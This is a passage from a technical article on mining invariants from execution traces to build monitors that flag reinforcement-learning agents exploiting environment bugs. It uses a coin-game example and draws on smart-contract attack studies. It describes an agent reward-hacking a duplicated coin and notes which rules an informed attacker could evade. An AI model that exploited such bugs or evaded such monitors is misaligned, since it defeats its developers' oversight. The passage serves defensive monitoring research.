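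Ernst and colleagues chose a limit of 0.01 partly to show what spurious rules look like, and they recommend a much smaller one for real use. At 0.01, a tool that tests a million candidate rules on random numbers could accept up to 10,000 coincidences. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes little extra data, since the ten-value rule then needs only 132 samples.

Each template has its own test. For "*a* < *b*", the Daikon manual gives the confidence as 1 − 1/2ⁿ after *n* samples, so the rule needs seven samples to reach the default limit of 0.99.

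These tests assume that samples are independent, but samples from a game aren't. An agent that moves one square at a time may spend 44 steps in columns 3 to 7 of a ten-column grid, and the formula would then support the rule "the agent's column is never 0". Daikon's developers had a related problem with loops, where the tool counted the same unchanged value many times. They solved it by counting a value again only after the program had set the variable again. This would help with the coin counts if the game updates them only when something happens, but not with the agent's position, which changes at nearly every step. Developers could instead take one sample per episode, which would leave 200 samples in the coin game.

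More seriously, no such test can make up for traces that never reach part of the game. "Held < on map" is true for the first 21 steps of the episode above. If every recording stopped there, the manual's formula would give the rule a confidence above 0.999999, but the rule would fail as soon as an agent picked up a third coin. Ernst and colleagues warn that the probability is only for deciding what to report, and is not the chance that a rule holds for all inputs.

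Daikon uses a different test for limits on a range. It reports a minimum if the values near it are about equally common and then stop, or if the minimum itself is much more common than expected, as if something had cut off lower values. Suppose the shortest of the 200 episodes took 31 steps. If human players produced the recordings, perhaps only one episode took 31 steps and the rest are scattered above it, and Daikon would probably report no minimum. But if many of the recordings come from a script that always walks the same 31-step route, many episodes will take exactly 31 steps, and Daikon will report 31 as the minimum even though that limit comes from the script's route.

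### Redundant rules, and the cost of checking

If "held + on map = 5" holds, Daikon leaves out "held + on map < 6" because the first implies the second. It also leaves out comparisons between unrelated quantities, such as a temperature and a time, when it has information about which variables are related. For a detector, these omissions mostly save work and make alarms easier to read, since twenty versions of one rule would all break together.

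The number of candidates grows with the cube of the number of variables, because the largest templates take three. The 2001 article summarises the running time roughly as

(*v*³ × *f* + *t* × *n*) × *p*

where *v* is the number of variables at a program point, *f* the time it takes to discard a false candidate, *t* the number of true rules, *n* the number of test runs and *p* the number of program points. Most false candidates fail within a few samples, so they cost little each. The true rules are few, but the tool has to check them against every sample.

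In a 563-line C program that finds and replaces text, an average program point had 6 variables, or 71 after Daikon added derived expressions such as the length of a list. Daikon took 220 seconds per program point to infer the rules from 1,000 test runs on a 450 MHz computer, and 540 seconds for 3,000 runs. According to the line fitted to the measurements, five times as many variables took about eight times as long. The article calls this growth "approximately" quadratic, but quadratic growth would mean 25 times as long.

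Environments can have many more variables. The 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory form 8,128 pairs and 341,376 triples. If the trace includes each byte's value before and after a step, there are 2.76 million triples, and most three-number templates apply to each triple in several orders.

The 2001 prototype also stored every sample, and it ran out of memory on one program point after about 3,500 test runs. Later versions are incremental. They read each sample once, update the list of candidates and throw the sample away, so the trace never has to be on disk. Ernst and colleagues describe four shortcuts that make this affordable:

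- If two variables have always been equal, the tool checks rules for only one of them. In the coin game the score always equals the coins held, so any rule about one is also a rule about the other.
- If a variable has never changed, the tool records its value and skips every other rule about that variable alone.
- If all the samples at one program point also count towards a more general one, a rule that holds at the general point needs no separate check.
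- If some rules logically imply another, the tool postpones the implied rule for as long as they all hold.

Together, these shortcuts remove 99% of the checks, according to a 2004 paper. Each shortcut has to be reversible, because Daikon cannot go back to samples it has thrown away. For example, if the score later differs from the coins held, Daikon creates separate candidate rules for the score. It can start from the rules that have survived for coins held, since the two variables had identical values until then.

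Xiao (2007), in *Performance Enhancements for a Dynamic Invariant Detector*, contrasts these optimisations with the brute-force checking in other detectors. Some of those detectors are still faster because they check far fewer candidates. One of them, DIDUCE, has a single template that records the values each bit of a variable has taken. It infers and monitors at the same time, printing a message whenever a new value forces it to loosen a rule. Its developers used it to explain several known errors and found two new ones. A detector this simple might suit an environment that runs thousands of steps per second, but it would never find the coin total.

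### What the coin game's bug breaks

From the 200 clean episodes, the tool might report these three rules among others:

- coins held + coins on the map = 5
- the score rises by 0 or 1 per step
- no episode ends in under 31 steps

Suppose the game has a bug. If the agent picks up a coin while bumping into a wall, the coin goes into its purse but also stays on the map. None of the clean recordings include this. During training, an agent triggers the bug by chance and then holds one coin while five remain on the map. The total is now 6 instead of 5, so a monitor flags the episode immediately, before the agent has gained any coins it didn't earn.

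The agent then stands by the wall and picks up the same coin repeatedly. The rule about the score always holds, because each pick-up still adds exactly one point. If the tool had also inferred "score ≤ 5", the sixth pick-up would violate it.

A different agent finds a shortcut and finishes in 24 steps with all five coins, which is exactly what its developers wanted. Its coin total and score are normal, but the monitor flags this episode as well because it falls below the 31-step minimum.

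The coin total is a structural invariant, which follows from how the game is meant to work, and the 31-step limit is a range invariant, taken from the values seen so far. Daikon doesn't label the two kinds, but adding recordings gives a rough way to tell them apart, because range invariants tend to change more often. With 1,000 test runs of the text program, Daikon inferred that one index lay between 0 and 92. With 3,000 runs it inferred 0 to 99, the correct range for an index into a list of 100 items. Such range changes were common in the comparison, while there was far less than one change per procedure in substantive relations. The set of invariants changed most between 500 and 1,000 runs and more slowly after that.

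Varied recordings help too. In another test from the 2001 article, Daikon traced a program that sums a list of numbers. When the lists had random lengths from 7 to 13, it reported that range as a rule. When the lengths and values came from a more spread-out distribution, the rules specific to the first set of lists disappeared, leaving almost exactly the textbook specification of the program. For the coin game, this suggests recording fast and slow players, and some who leave without all the coins.

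A missing rule can also be informative. Two programmers modifying the text program expected one position to always be smaller than another, but Daikon reported only "smaller than or equal to". They looked up the samples where the two were equal and found that the program was writing past the end of a 100-item list. The 5,542 tests that came with the program had apparently missed this. Similarly, a developer who expects "held + on map = 5" but doesn't see it in the output has reason to look for a coin bug before training begins.

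### Candidates from a language model

Tools that use templates propose many meaningless rules and miss others that are obvious to anyone who reads the code. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) replaces the templates with a language model. The paper's tool, Oca, gives the model a Java method and its surrounding code and prompts it for rules that should hold when the method starts or finishes. Oca then inserts the rules into the program, runs the project's tests, and keeps the rules that were checked at least once and were never false.

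One example method converts a value to a requested type. Oca inferred that the method returns the value unchanged if it already fits the type, while Daikon inferred only that a helper object stays the same. On average, 28% of the rules that Oca kept call a project-specific method and 5% relate more than three variables, and Daikon's templates can't express either kind.

| Measure | Oca | Daikon |
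| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of sampled rules that are not true in general | 18% | 76% |
| Real bugs exposed, out of 25 | 9 | 4 |
| Total running time | 566 minutes | 2,817 minutes |
| Disk space | 27 GB | 827 GB |

The figure of 76% is discouraging for anyone who wants to use Daikon's rules as alarms, because every rule that isn't generally true could cause a false alarm. By contrast, Ernst and colleagues report in the 2007 paper that a program verifier could prove over 95% of Daikon's rules in earlier experiments with Java programs. The two figures come from different programs, tests and ways of judging a rule, and neither comes from reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning environment can easily supply millions of samples, which should eliminate more coincidences than a project's test suite does, but those samples will cover only the few ways of playing in the recordings.

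A language model's rules can contain any code, so checking one might change the program's state or never finish. For example, a rule that moved a coin while counting the coins would add a bug to the environment. Oca cannot prove in advance that a rule is harmless. If a test fails while the rules are running, Oca searches for the rule responsible and disables it. If a run hangs, Oca stops it and disables the rule that was executing. An environment with few tests would lack most of this protection.

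For the coin game, a model that reads the source code could well propose that the total stays the same on every level, whatever the number of coins. It might also misread the bug as intended behaviour and write an exception for it. Checking the rule against clean traces wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the unnecessary exception wouldn't make the rule false on any of them.

### Rules about the order of events

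In some exploits, every number looks normal but events happen in the wrong order. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) showed how to infer rules about order from traces, and gave specification mining its name.

Their main example is a program that accepts network connections. It must create a socket (an endpoint for communication), attach it to an address, start listening, accept a connection, read and write, and finally close the connection. The trace lists these calls with their arguments. Mining them takes four steps:

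1. Link calls that depend on each other. If one call returns socket 7 and a later call uses socket 7, the later call depends on the earlier one.
2. Cut the trace into scenarios, which are short groups of linked calls, and replace particular values with standard names. Socket 7 in one scenario and socket 12 in another both become *x*, so the tool can see that they follow the same pattern.
3. Learn a finite automaton from the scenarios. This is a diagram of states joined by arrows, where each arrow carries an event, and a sequence of events is allowed if a path through the diagram matches it. The learner starts with a tree of all the sequences it has seen and merges states that are likely to lead to the same next few events. Merging creates loops, so from examples with two or three reads it can learn that any number is allowed.
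4. Remove arrows that a typical sequence is unlikely to use.

The last step makes the method somewhat tolerant of bad recordings. Bodík's project page, *Specification Mining*, compares it to a vote on what the program normally does. Daikon discards the coin-total invariant after a single contrary sample, whereas an automaton learner can treat one odd sequence in a thousand as noise. However, it may also remove a rare but legitimate event.

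In the coin game, each coin would have its own scenario. In every clean recording, the agent picks up a given coin at most once, so the automaton has a single "pick up" arrow with nothing after it. If an agent picks up the same coin twice, the automaton rejects that scenario. This check catches the bug one pick-up later than the coin total does and requires a trace that identifies each coin, but it works on levels with any number of coins.

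Ammons and colleagues tested their miner on programs for the X11 window system. Under a published convention, a program that claims ownership of selected text must pass along the time of the event that prompted the claim. The miner failed to find this rule when trained on all the programs at once, because several of them broke it and the training set was small. The researchers then added programs one at a time, checking each new trace against the current automaton and having an expert examine the traces that failed.

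| Result of the check | Programs |
| --- | --- |
| Passed | 4 |
| Failed because the automaton was too narrow | 6 |
| Failed because of a bug | 2 |
| Failed because the program broke the convention harmlessly | 3 |

Only 2 of the 11 failures were bugs. Six were due to narrowness, and five of those came early, before the automaton had been trained on much variety. The other three were harmless. They came from programs that used the selection mechanism for a purpose the convention didn't cover, and more training data of the same kind would not have prevented them. The final automaton had six states and nine arrows and closely matched the written convention, but an expert had chosen which parts to keep because there was too little data to choose them automatically.

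Temporal logic, which Varvaressos and colleagues used for their hand-written game rules, is another way to express order. A version called signal temporal logic adds time limits to operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and applies them to quantities that vary over time. A rule for the coin game could be:

G (picked up → F[0, *k*] gone from map)

G again means "always", and F[0, *k*] means "at some point within the next *k* steps". The miner chooses *k*. If every coin in the clean traces disappears within one step of a pick-up, *k* = 1 is the smallest value that fits, and the bug breaks the rule one step after the first faulty pick-up.

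*Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to choose such numbers. For each trace, the miner calculates how far the rule is from failing. For the rule "the speed is always below *c*", this margin is *c* minus the highest speed in the trace. If the margin is zero or negative for any trace, the miner raises *c*. Otherwise it lowers *c* until the smallest margin is nearly zero. If the top speeds in three traces are 3.1, 3.2 and 3.4, the limit ends up just above 3.4. A slightly faster agent that doesn't exploit a bug would break that limit, just as the 24-step route broke the 31-step limit, so the more elaborate notation doesn't make the numbers in a rule more reliable.

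### What researchers have mined from agents' traces

Researchers have mined rules from reinforcement learning traces. Most of this work describes the policy, which is how the agent chooses actions, and is not aimed at finding exploits of environment bugs.

In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) trained agents on six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. They recorded 600 episodes in each environment and mined rules about which actions the agent takes or avoids. For example, one rule is that the agent avoids going north when there is a wall to the north. They then used the game's symmetry to create matching rules for east, south and west, and compared the agent's score with and without being forced to obey all four. A higher score with the rules means that the agent had learned something useful for one direction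 without applying it to the others.

Depending on the environment, between 5% and 16% of the rule sets revealed such a weakness. Enforcing a combination of the helpful ones raised the average reward in one driving task from 48.1 to 193.8, while doubling the training time raised it only to 74.3.

The mined rules only had to be right 90% of the time, because they describe a tendency of the agent. A rule about the environment is stricter, since even one extra coin is a sign of a bug. If the agent in the coin game had learned the wall trick, its policy rules would include something like "stay by the wall when there is a coin there". Such a rule could help a person understand the exploit, but it wouldn't flag the exploiting episodes, because they would satisfy it.

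*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) also turns recorded states and actions into a readable approximation of a policy, but a person first has to describe the environment and the possible actions in logical terms. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) learns formulas that separate desirable strategies from undesirable ones. This approach might describe how exploiting agents differ from honest ones, but it needs examples of both, so someone would have to find the exploit first.

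Fan and colleagues mine an agent's safety limits from recordings without safety violations. A person writes the form of the rule, such as a limit on speed or position, and the miner fits the numbers to the recordings. They do this to test whether the agent stays safe when something disturbs its observations, not to look for bugs in the environment.

The simulator study described earlier, *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, comes closer because its rules describe the environment. It can also recover these rules from recordings without a list of templates. The method multiplies the recorded variables in every combination up to a chosen size, then uses linear algebra to find a weighted sum of these products that stays constant.

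The method finds conserved quantities such as energy by looking at changes from one step to the next. Energy differs between episodes, but in an episode without a motor or friction, its change at each step is always zero. In the coin game, the same method would find that the change in coins held plus the change in coins on the map is zero. This is the four-variable rule that Daikon's templates can't express, and it would hold on every level.

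Redundancy is a problem here too. In a search for the energy of the Acrobot arm, 14 of the possible combinations were just a known rule multiplied by something else, and the method had to remove them before it could find anything new.

The researchers deliberately put 15 faults into simulators, such as a wrong mass. Without measurement noise, their test identified the broken equation in all 15 cases and raised no observed false alarms. Comparing paired runs of the faulty and correct simulators also detected every fault, but couldn't identify which equation had failed. A standard statistical test given the same measurements identified the equation almost as well, so most of the benefit came from having the right equations. In an exploit detector, the equivalent would be an alarm that identifies the coin total as the source of the problem, rather than only flagging an unusual episode.

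They also compared 350 pairs of software releases across 11 reinforcement learning environments and found no evidence that the simulated physics had changed between releases. They did find a fault in Reacher, an environment in which a robot arm reaches for a target. The function that produces the agent's observation was reading an outdated position.

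## The closest measured evidence: invariants against attacks on smart contracts

Unlike the researchers who put those 15 faults into simulators, people who attack smart contracts stand to gain a great deal from exploiting faults. A smart contract is a program that holds money and pays it out according to its code. It runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and most of the best-known contracts run on the Ethereum blockchain.

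A smart contract resembles a training environment. Anyone can call its public functions in any order, much as an agent can take any action, and whoever triggers a bug in the code can profit from it. The blockchain records every call to the contract, with its inputs and the changes it caused, so a complete trace is already available for mining. Attacks on contracts are therefore the nearest thing to a field test of mined invariants, although none of the results come from reinforcement learning.

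Users act on a contract through transactions. One transaction can make a long series of calls, and either all of it takes effect or none of it does. Programmers can put a condition into a function, and if the condition is false, Ethereum cancels the whole transaction. A check that detects an attack therefore also stops it.

### Limits learned from past transactions

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts (Extended Version)*, built Trace2Inv, a tool that mines invariants from a contract's past transactions. They wanted templates that security experts already used, so they collected 2,181 conditions from 63 projects that a leading auditing firm had reviewed. They sorted 826 of these into eight categories, which cover:

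- who may call a function
- how soon a user may call again
- how much computation a call may use
- whether a call may re-enter a function that is still running
- how far a price may move
- how large certain totals may grow
- how much money may flow in or out
- how large or small other values that affect a payment may be

The categories contain 23 templates. The researchers left out another 1,098 conditions, about half of the collection, because each made sense for only one project.

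Most of the templates are limits, which Trace2Inv sets to the largest or smallest value in the training data. For price ranges, it adds a margin of 20%. A few templates have no value to set, such as the direct-caller rule, which requires users to call the function themselves and not through another contract. Trace2Inv keeps such a rule only if no transaction in the training data breaks it.

An attack from October 2020 shows why such simple rules can work. Harvest Finance, a service that invests its users' deposits, lost about $33.8 million. It relied on another service for the price of USDC, a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar. The attacker borrowed a large sum, pushed up that price, deposited 49.98 million USDC while Harvest overvalued it, let the price fall back, and withdrew 50.30 million. One transaction did this three times. It withdrew more money than any earlier transaction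 and used 9.9 million units of computation, while the previous record was 5.1 million. It was also the first to withdraw money through another contract.

None of these records describes the bug, which was in how Harvest valued deposits. A limit on withdrawals would have caught the attack anyway, because a thief has to withdraw the money.

Chen and colleagues tested the templates on 27 attacks from 2020 to 2022, which involved 42 contracts and each caused losses of more than $300,000. Trace2Inv mined invariants from 70% of each contract's history and checked them on the remaining 30%, which included the attack. The table gives results for eight of the templates. False alarms are the share of ordinary transactions that a rule blocked, averaged over the contracts it applied to. The last column counts the attacks that would still have failed completely if the attacker had known about the rule.

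| Template | Attacks blocked, of 27 | False alarms per ordinary transaction | Still blocked if the attacker knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-flow limit: maximum for a value that affects a payment | 18 | 1.6% | 12 |
| Starting-gas limit: maximum computation available to a call | 18 | 2.4% | 0 |
| Token-outflow limit: maximum size of one payment | 17 | 0.4% | 12 |
| Direct-caller rule | 15 | 0.2% | 15 |
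| Gas-used limit: maximum computation a call uses | 15 | 2.6% | 15 |
| Same-block rule: no paying in and withdrawing within a few seconds | 11 | 0% | 10 |
| Total-supply limit: maximum number of tokens in existence | 7 | 7.9% | 2 |
| Price range | 5 | 22.3% | 3 |

The averages are rough because a contract with 28 transactions counts as much as one with 95,345. The smaller contract has only about eight test transactions, so one false alarm gives it a false alarm rate of more than 10%.

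The rule that keeps a price within its recorded range raises by far the most false alarms. Prices drift, and once a price leaves that range, the rule blocks every transaction until the price returns or someone updates the limit. Limits on total supply have the same problem. Limits on a single payment raise far fewer false alarms because behavior within a single transaction changes less over time. For a training environment, it would make sense to prefer limits on quantities that reset at each step over limits on quantities like the agent's average score, which is supposed to rise throughout training.

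The last column reflects the researchers' judgement, since no attacker actually tried to get around the rules. The starting-gas limit blocked 18 attacks, as many as any other template, but in 17 of them an informed attacker could still have made about the same profit. The direct-caller rule would still have stopped all 15 of the attacks it blocked, though Chen and colleagues warn that a planned change to Ethereum would make it easy to avoid.

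### Combining the rules

The Trace2Inv summary reports up to 23 of the 27 attacks blocked and false-alarm rates as low as 0.28%, but these figures come from two different combinations of rules. The first raises an alarm if a transaction breaks any one of three rules. The second does so if a transaction breaks the direct-caller rule, or both the same-block rule and the data-flow limit.

*Enforcing Control Flow Integrity on DeFi Smart Contracts* (Chen, Minwalla and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with three of the same researchers, tested both combinations again on 37 attacks.

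| Alarm if a transaction breaks | Attacks blocked, first test | False alarms per ordinary transaction | Still blocked if the attacker knows | Attacks blocked, second test | False alarms, second test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct-caller rule, gas-used limit or data-flow limit | 23 of 27 | 3.99% | 20 | 34 of 37 | 3.14% |
| Direct-caller rule, or both same-block rule and data-flow limit | 20 of 27 | 0.28% | 18 | 29 of 37 | 0.23% |

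The second combination misses three more attacks in the first test but has 93% fewer false alarms. Requiring two rules to fail together works here because attacks tend to be unusual in several ways at once, while honest users are typically unusual in only one.

The second test matters because the researchers had chosen the combinations by trying them on the same 27 attacks, which could have made the combinations look better than they were. The results held up, although 21 of the 37 attacks came from the earlier study's list. The second test also left out attacks that need only one simple call. These leave fewer traces, so the shares of blocked attacks are probably somewhat too high.

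The 2025 paper mainly studied the order of calls. In 32 of the 37 attacks, the attacker called the contract's functions in a sequence that no earlier transaction had used. Four of the other five looked ordinary at the top level but had unusual calls nested inside. This is encouraging for rules about the order of events, such as the automata that Ammons and colleagues mined. The paper's tool, CrossGuard, allows only simple patterns of calls and needs no recordings. It blocked 35 of the 37 attacks, with false alarms on 1.19% of the ordinary transactions in the test data. Recordings helped mainly by showing which unusual behaviour was harmless. When the researchers also let CrossGuard accept every pattern in the training data, false alarms fell to 0.15% and it still blocked 35 attacks.

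Chen and colleagues had counted two alarms in the first study as false, but closer inspection showed that they were real attacks on two of the victims, Rari Capital and Yearn, from before the earliest reported ones. These attacks had gone unlabelled even though the whole history was public and a lot of money had gone missing. An environment's recordings probably contain some unnoticed exploits too, so when developers mine invariants from them, some alarms that look false may be worth rechecking.

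The false-alarm rates in both tests come from ordinary traffic, most of which looks nothing like an attack. *TxBench* (2026) sets up a harder test, with a target of 2,024 legitimate transactions, two for each attack. Some are set aside to match attacks that create new contracts. Of the rest, half perform complicated operations that attackers also use, and another 30% involve large sums. An agent that has found a highly effective but legitimate strategy is more like these transactions than like an everyday payment, so false-alarm rates from ordinary traffic are little help in predicting whether a detector would flag it.

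### Invariants written after the attack

In *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals*, Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues (2026) at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm took real attacks on Ethereum contracts from a public collection and examined whether one good invariant could have stopped each of them. For each attack, two researchers separately spent up to eight hours writing an invariant, using the contract's code, a working copy of the attack and reports on it. A third researcher settled disagreements.

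They wrote suitable invariants for 28 attacks, which became a benchmark called InvariantEval. When they added the invariants to the contracts and ran the attacks again, all 28 failed. As they point out, this perfect score follows from how they built the benchmark. For another 25 attacks, they could not write a suitable invariant because they did not know the contract well enough or ran out of time. In total, people who already knew exactly what the attacker had done found a working invariant in 28 of 53 cases.

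To find out whether the invariants would have disturbed honest users, Bobadilla and colleagues reran past transactions. Their replay tool restores the blockchain to its state just before a transaction and compares three traces:

- the original trace, which is what actually happened
- the recompiled trace, from running the transaction again on a fresh copy of the unchanged contract
- the hardened trace, from running it on the contract with the invariant added

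The tool compares the traces by whether the transaction succeeded, whether each call inside it succeeded, and which stored values changed. If the recompiled trace differs from the original, the replay is faulty and the result is inconclusive. If those two match but the hardened trace differs, the invariant must have caused the difference. Developers could use the same method on an environment if they can save and restore its complete state, including its random numbers.

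Of 108,637 past transactions, 106,815 (98.3%) came out the same with the invariant in place. Another 296 were inconclusive, and 1,526 (1.4%) changed. But two very busy contracts account for 93% of all the transactions and only four of those that changed. Among the other contracts' 7,838 transactions, 1,522 (19%) changed.

Not all of these changes are mistakes. Bobadilla and colleagues looked for the reason in each of the ten contracts affected.

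| Why transactions changed | Transactions | Contracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The invariant was too strict about who may call a function | 870 | 2 |
| Users broke the intended rules without meaning any harm | 467 | 2 |
| A numerical limit was too tight | 99 | 3 |
| The transactions were earlier attacks, or rescues by friendly hackers | 90 | 3 |

The first and third rows are false alarms, and they make up almost two thirds of the changes. In one contract, the invariant allowed only the project's governing body to call a function. But an automatic helper had been legitimately calling it on a schedule, and the invariant blocked 88 of the 93 recorded transactions.

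Tight numerical limits affected fewer transactions but more contracts. The clearest example is Inverse Finance, a lending service. Its invariant requires a price to stay within 10% of a reference value. This stops the attack, but it also changed 41 of the 49 past transactions, because the price had often moved further than that in normal trading. Bobadilla and colleagues think a wider limit that adapts to how much the price is moving would have avoided this and still stopped the attack. An invariant miner would at least have made the limit wide enough for all the recorded prices, but the right width is hard to find even with recordings. Trace2Inv fitted its price ranges to recorded prices and added a margin, and the ranges still blocked 22.3% of ordinary transactions later on.

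The second and fourth rows show a different problem for mining. On Nimbus, a trading service, 466 of 862 past transactions changed because ordinary traders had been getting deals the service's rules were supposed to forbid. Daikon would discard the correct rule at the first of these trades. The hand-written invariant failed on at least one past transaction in 10 of the 22 contracts with any history to replay. A tool that keeps only rules without exceptions could not have mined those ten invariants from the full histories, however good its templates were.

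### What the automatic tools found

Bobadilla and colleagues also ran three tools that generate invariants automatically and checked whether any of them produced the hand-written invariant.

| Tool | Where its invariants come from | Contracts with any result, of 28 | Matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InvCon | Past transactions | 13 | 0 |
| InvCon+ | Past transactions, then a check against the code | 24 | 0 |
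| FLAMES | A language model reading the code | 28 | 2 |

InvCon passes a contract's transaction history to Daikon. *Automated Invariant Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2024) tested it on 361 contracts that follow a common standard for tokens, the units of currency that contracts create. InvCon produced 413 invariants per contract but found only 19% of the rules that experts expect such contracts to follow. One reason is that Ethereum's account addresses are too long for Daikon's integers, so Daikon cannot handle them properly.

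Liu and colleagues built a successor, InvCon+. Its templates suit contracts better, and one adds up all the balances in a table. It can also infer preconditions. For example, the rule that a payment lowers the sender's balance fails when people pay themselves, so the tool adds the condition that sender and recipient differ. InvCon+ then uses a verifier to try to prove each candidate invariant from the contract's code, and drops those it cannot prove. It kept 46 invariants per contract and found 80% of the expected rules.

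Proving invariants removes those that held only by coincidence, but an exploit can't break a rule that the code can never break. A proved invariant can therefore catch an exploit only if the verifier's model of the code leaves out something the attacker relies on, for example by treating numbers as unlimited in size.

*FLAMES* (Eshghie, Morello and colleagues, 2025) works without any traces. It trained a language model to fill in hidden conditions that programmers had written in real contracts. For a new contract, the model fills in conditions at the start or end of a function. In a test on 108 vulnerable contracts, the best versions stopped 22 of the exploits without breaking the contract's normal functions. The researchers had placed the conditions at spots they knew to be vulnerable, which a developer looking for unknown bugs could not do.

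Many of the conditions were harmless but useless. In one contract, an attacker could withdraw the same money repeatedly before the contract updated the balance. The model added conditions requiring the withdrawal to be more than zero and the remaining balance to stay above a minimum. Both are sensible, but an attacker making small withdrawals satisfies them. About a third of the conditions from the larger version of FLAMES broke something that used to work.

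The two matches for FLAMES in InvariantEval were the price limit for Inverse Finance and a condition for APEMAGA, a token contract with a function that let anyone destroy other people's tokens. The missing condition was that callers may only use the function on their own account. Programmers often write such conditions, so a model that has seen many contracts can guess this one from the code.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

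Trace2Inv blocked 20 to 23 of 27 attacks, while the tools in the KTH study found 0 to 2 of 28 invariants. The KTH study did not run Trace2Inv, and it also counted success differently. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if any mined rule stopped it, regardless of the rule's content. Bobadilla and colleagues counted only exact matches with the invariant they had written, because the tools' output didn't specify precisely enough how to add the rules to a contract.

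Exact matching can miss useful rules. The costliest attack in InvariantEval was on BeautyChain, a token contract with a function that pays the same amount to several people. To see whether the sender could afford it, the function multiplied the amount by the number of recipients. Ethereum's integers wrap round to zero at 2²⁵⁶, so the total for two payments of 2²⁵⁵ came out as zero, and the attacker could make them without owning anything. The hand-written invariant limits the amount before the multiplication:

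amount ≤ (2²⁵⁶ − 1) / number of recipients

Liu and colleagues point out that a more general rule would also stop this attack:

sum of all balances = total supply

This is the coin total from the grid game on a larger scale. It is a structural invariant that anyone could mine from honest transactions, and it does not involve multiplication or this particular function. A tool scored by exact matching gets no credit for finding it. The check needs care because the attack created exactly 2²⁵⁶ tokens, so a monitor that added up the balances with the same wrapping integers would get the old total and miss the theft.

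The counting method explains only part of the gap. Chen and colleagues also ran InvCon+ on their own 27 attacks, in a study that included two of InvCon+'s three developers. By their count of blocked attacks, InvCon+ stopped 3 of the 27, which is far closer to its result at KTH than to Trace2Inv's.

| On the same 27 attacks | Trace2Inv, second combination | InvCon+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks blocked | 20 | 3 |
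| Invariants per contract | 12 | 2,054 |
| False alarms per ordinary transaction | 0.28% | 73.55% |

InvCon+ produced invariants for only 11 of the 42 contracts, mostly because it could not process the others, and it protected 8 of those 11. But it raised so many false alarms that blocking three out of four transactions at random would have done about as well. Many of these rules cannot have been proved, since a proved rule would not fail on ordinary transactions. Chen and colleagues describe them as verified against the transaction history, which is a much weaker check than a proof.

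The choice of templates therefore seems to matter more than the way of counting. Trace2Inv's few templates describe things that thieves tend to do, such as withdrawing a lot of money or acting through their own contract. InvCon+ looks for anything that has always been true, most of which has nothing to do with theft. Trace2Inv was also tested only on large thefts, and 17 of the 27 used huge short-term loans, which tend to involve larger amounts than any seen before. InvariantEval includes thefts as small as $979, which a limit on payment size might well let through.

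Expert knowledge alone isn't enough either. Chen and colleagues also tested TxSpector, which checks for eight attack patterns that experts defined in advance and doesn't use the contract's history. It detected 7 of the 27 attacks and raised false alarms on 15.3% of ordinary transactions. The best results came from templates that experts chose and a tool fitted to each contract.

### How training an agent differs

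Trace2Inv's limits work largely because attackers take a lot of money at once. An agent exploiting a bug can collect its reward in ordinary amounts, as in the coin game. A limit on the whole episode's reward would also flag agents that had learned to earn more than the recorded runs without exploiting a bug. Training pushes agents to keep increasing their reward, whereas people who use a lending service aren't trying to exceed past transaction amounts.

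Other templates have no obvious counterpart in reinforcement learning environments. The direct-caller rule, for example, separates people from programs, but every agent is a program. Building an equivalent set of templates for environments would require studying many known exploits to find what they have in common. Contracts are an easier case because they share a programming language, a few standards and a purpose, while an arcade game and a software repository have much less in common. Even among contracts, about half of the conditions that auditors saw made sense for only one project.

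A false-alarm rate of 0.28% of transactions may be tolerable on a blockchain, where a blocked user can often try again with a smaller payment. But a training run has far more steps than most contracts have transactions, so the same rate per step could produce an unmanageable number of alarms.

A reinforcement learning agent is easier to catch than a smart contract attacker in one respect, because it practises inside the environment that the monitor is watching. It usually finds a bug by accident and needs many episodes to learn to use it reliably, so the monitor has many chances to catch it. An attacker, by contrast, can rehearse on a private copy of the blockchain, much as Bobadilla and colleagues did when they replayed old attacks, and the first public attempt may take all the money.

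## How many false alarms to expect

A monitor that watches an agent for a million episodes has many chances to flag legitimate play by mistake. For range invariants, a short calculation gives the expected number of false alarms and requires almost no information about the environment.

### How often honest play leaves a recorded range

Suppose developers record *n* clean episodes of the coin game and time each one so precisely that no two times are equal. The tool reports the shortest and longest times as limits. Then someone plays one more honest episode. One of the *n* + 1 episodes must be the longest. If the episodes are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same values is equally likely, each has the same chance of being the longest. The new episode therefore exceeds the upper limit with probability 1/(*n* + 1). It falls below the lower limit with the same probability, and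 it can't do both, so it leaves the range with probability

2/(*n* + 1)

The expected false alarm rate is about 1% after 200 recordings and 0.02% after 10,000, whether the times cluster tightly or vary widely. The formula gives an average, though, and the true rate varies from one set of recordings to another. With 10,000 recordings, it will be less than half the average about a quarter of the time, and more than twice the average about 9% of the time.

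Ties make false alarms rarer, because a value equal to the limit doesn't break it. Honest play in the coin game can't score above 5, so once a recording reaches 5, honest play will never break the upper limit. It will also never break a true structural invariant, such as the coin total. If the monitor checks a quantity at every step, the formula applies to each episode's highest and lowest values. The formula then gives an upper bound, because one episode can break both limits.

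A monitor checks many ranges at once. With 100 quantities and 10,000 clean episodes, an honest episode breaks 100 × 2/10,001 ranges on average, or about 0.02. The chance of breaking at least one range can't be higher than this average, so at most about 2% of honest episodes raise an alarm. If the quantities are independent, the chance is 1.98%. If all 100 rise and fall together, an episode that breaks one range breaks them all, and the chance is 0.02%.

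The formula assumes that later episodes resemble the recorded ones. An agent's behavior changes as it learns, so it may leave the ranges more often than the formula predicts, even when it isn't exploiting a bug.

### What share of the alarms is real

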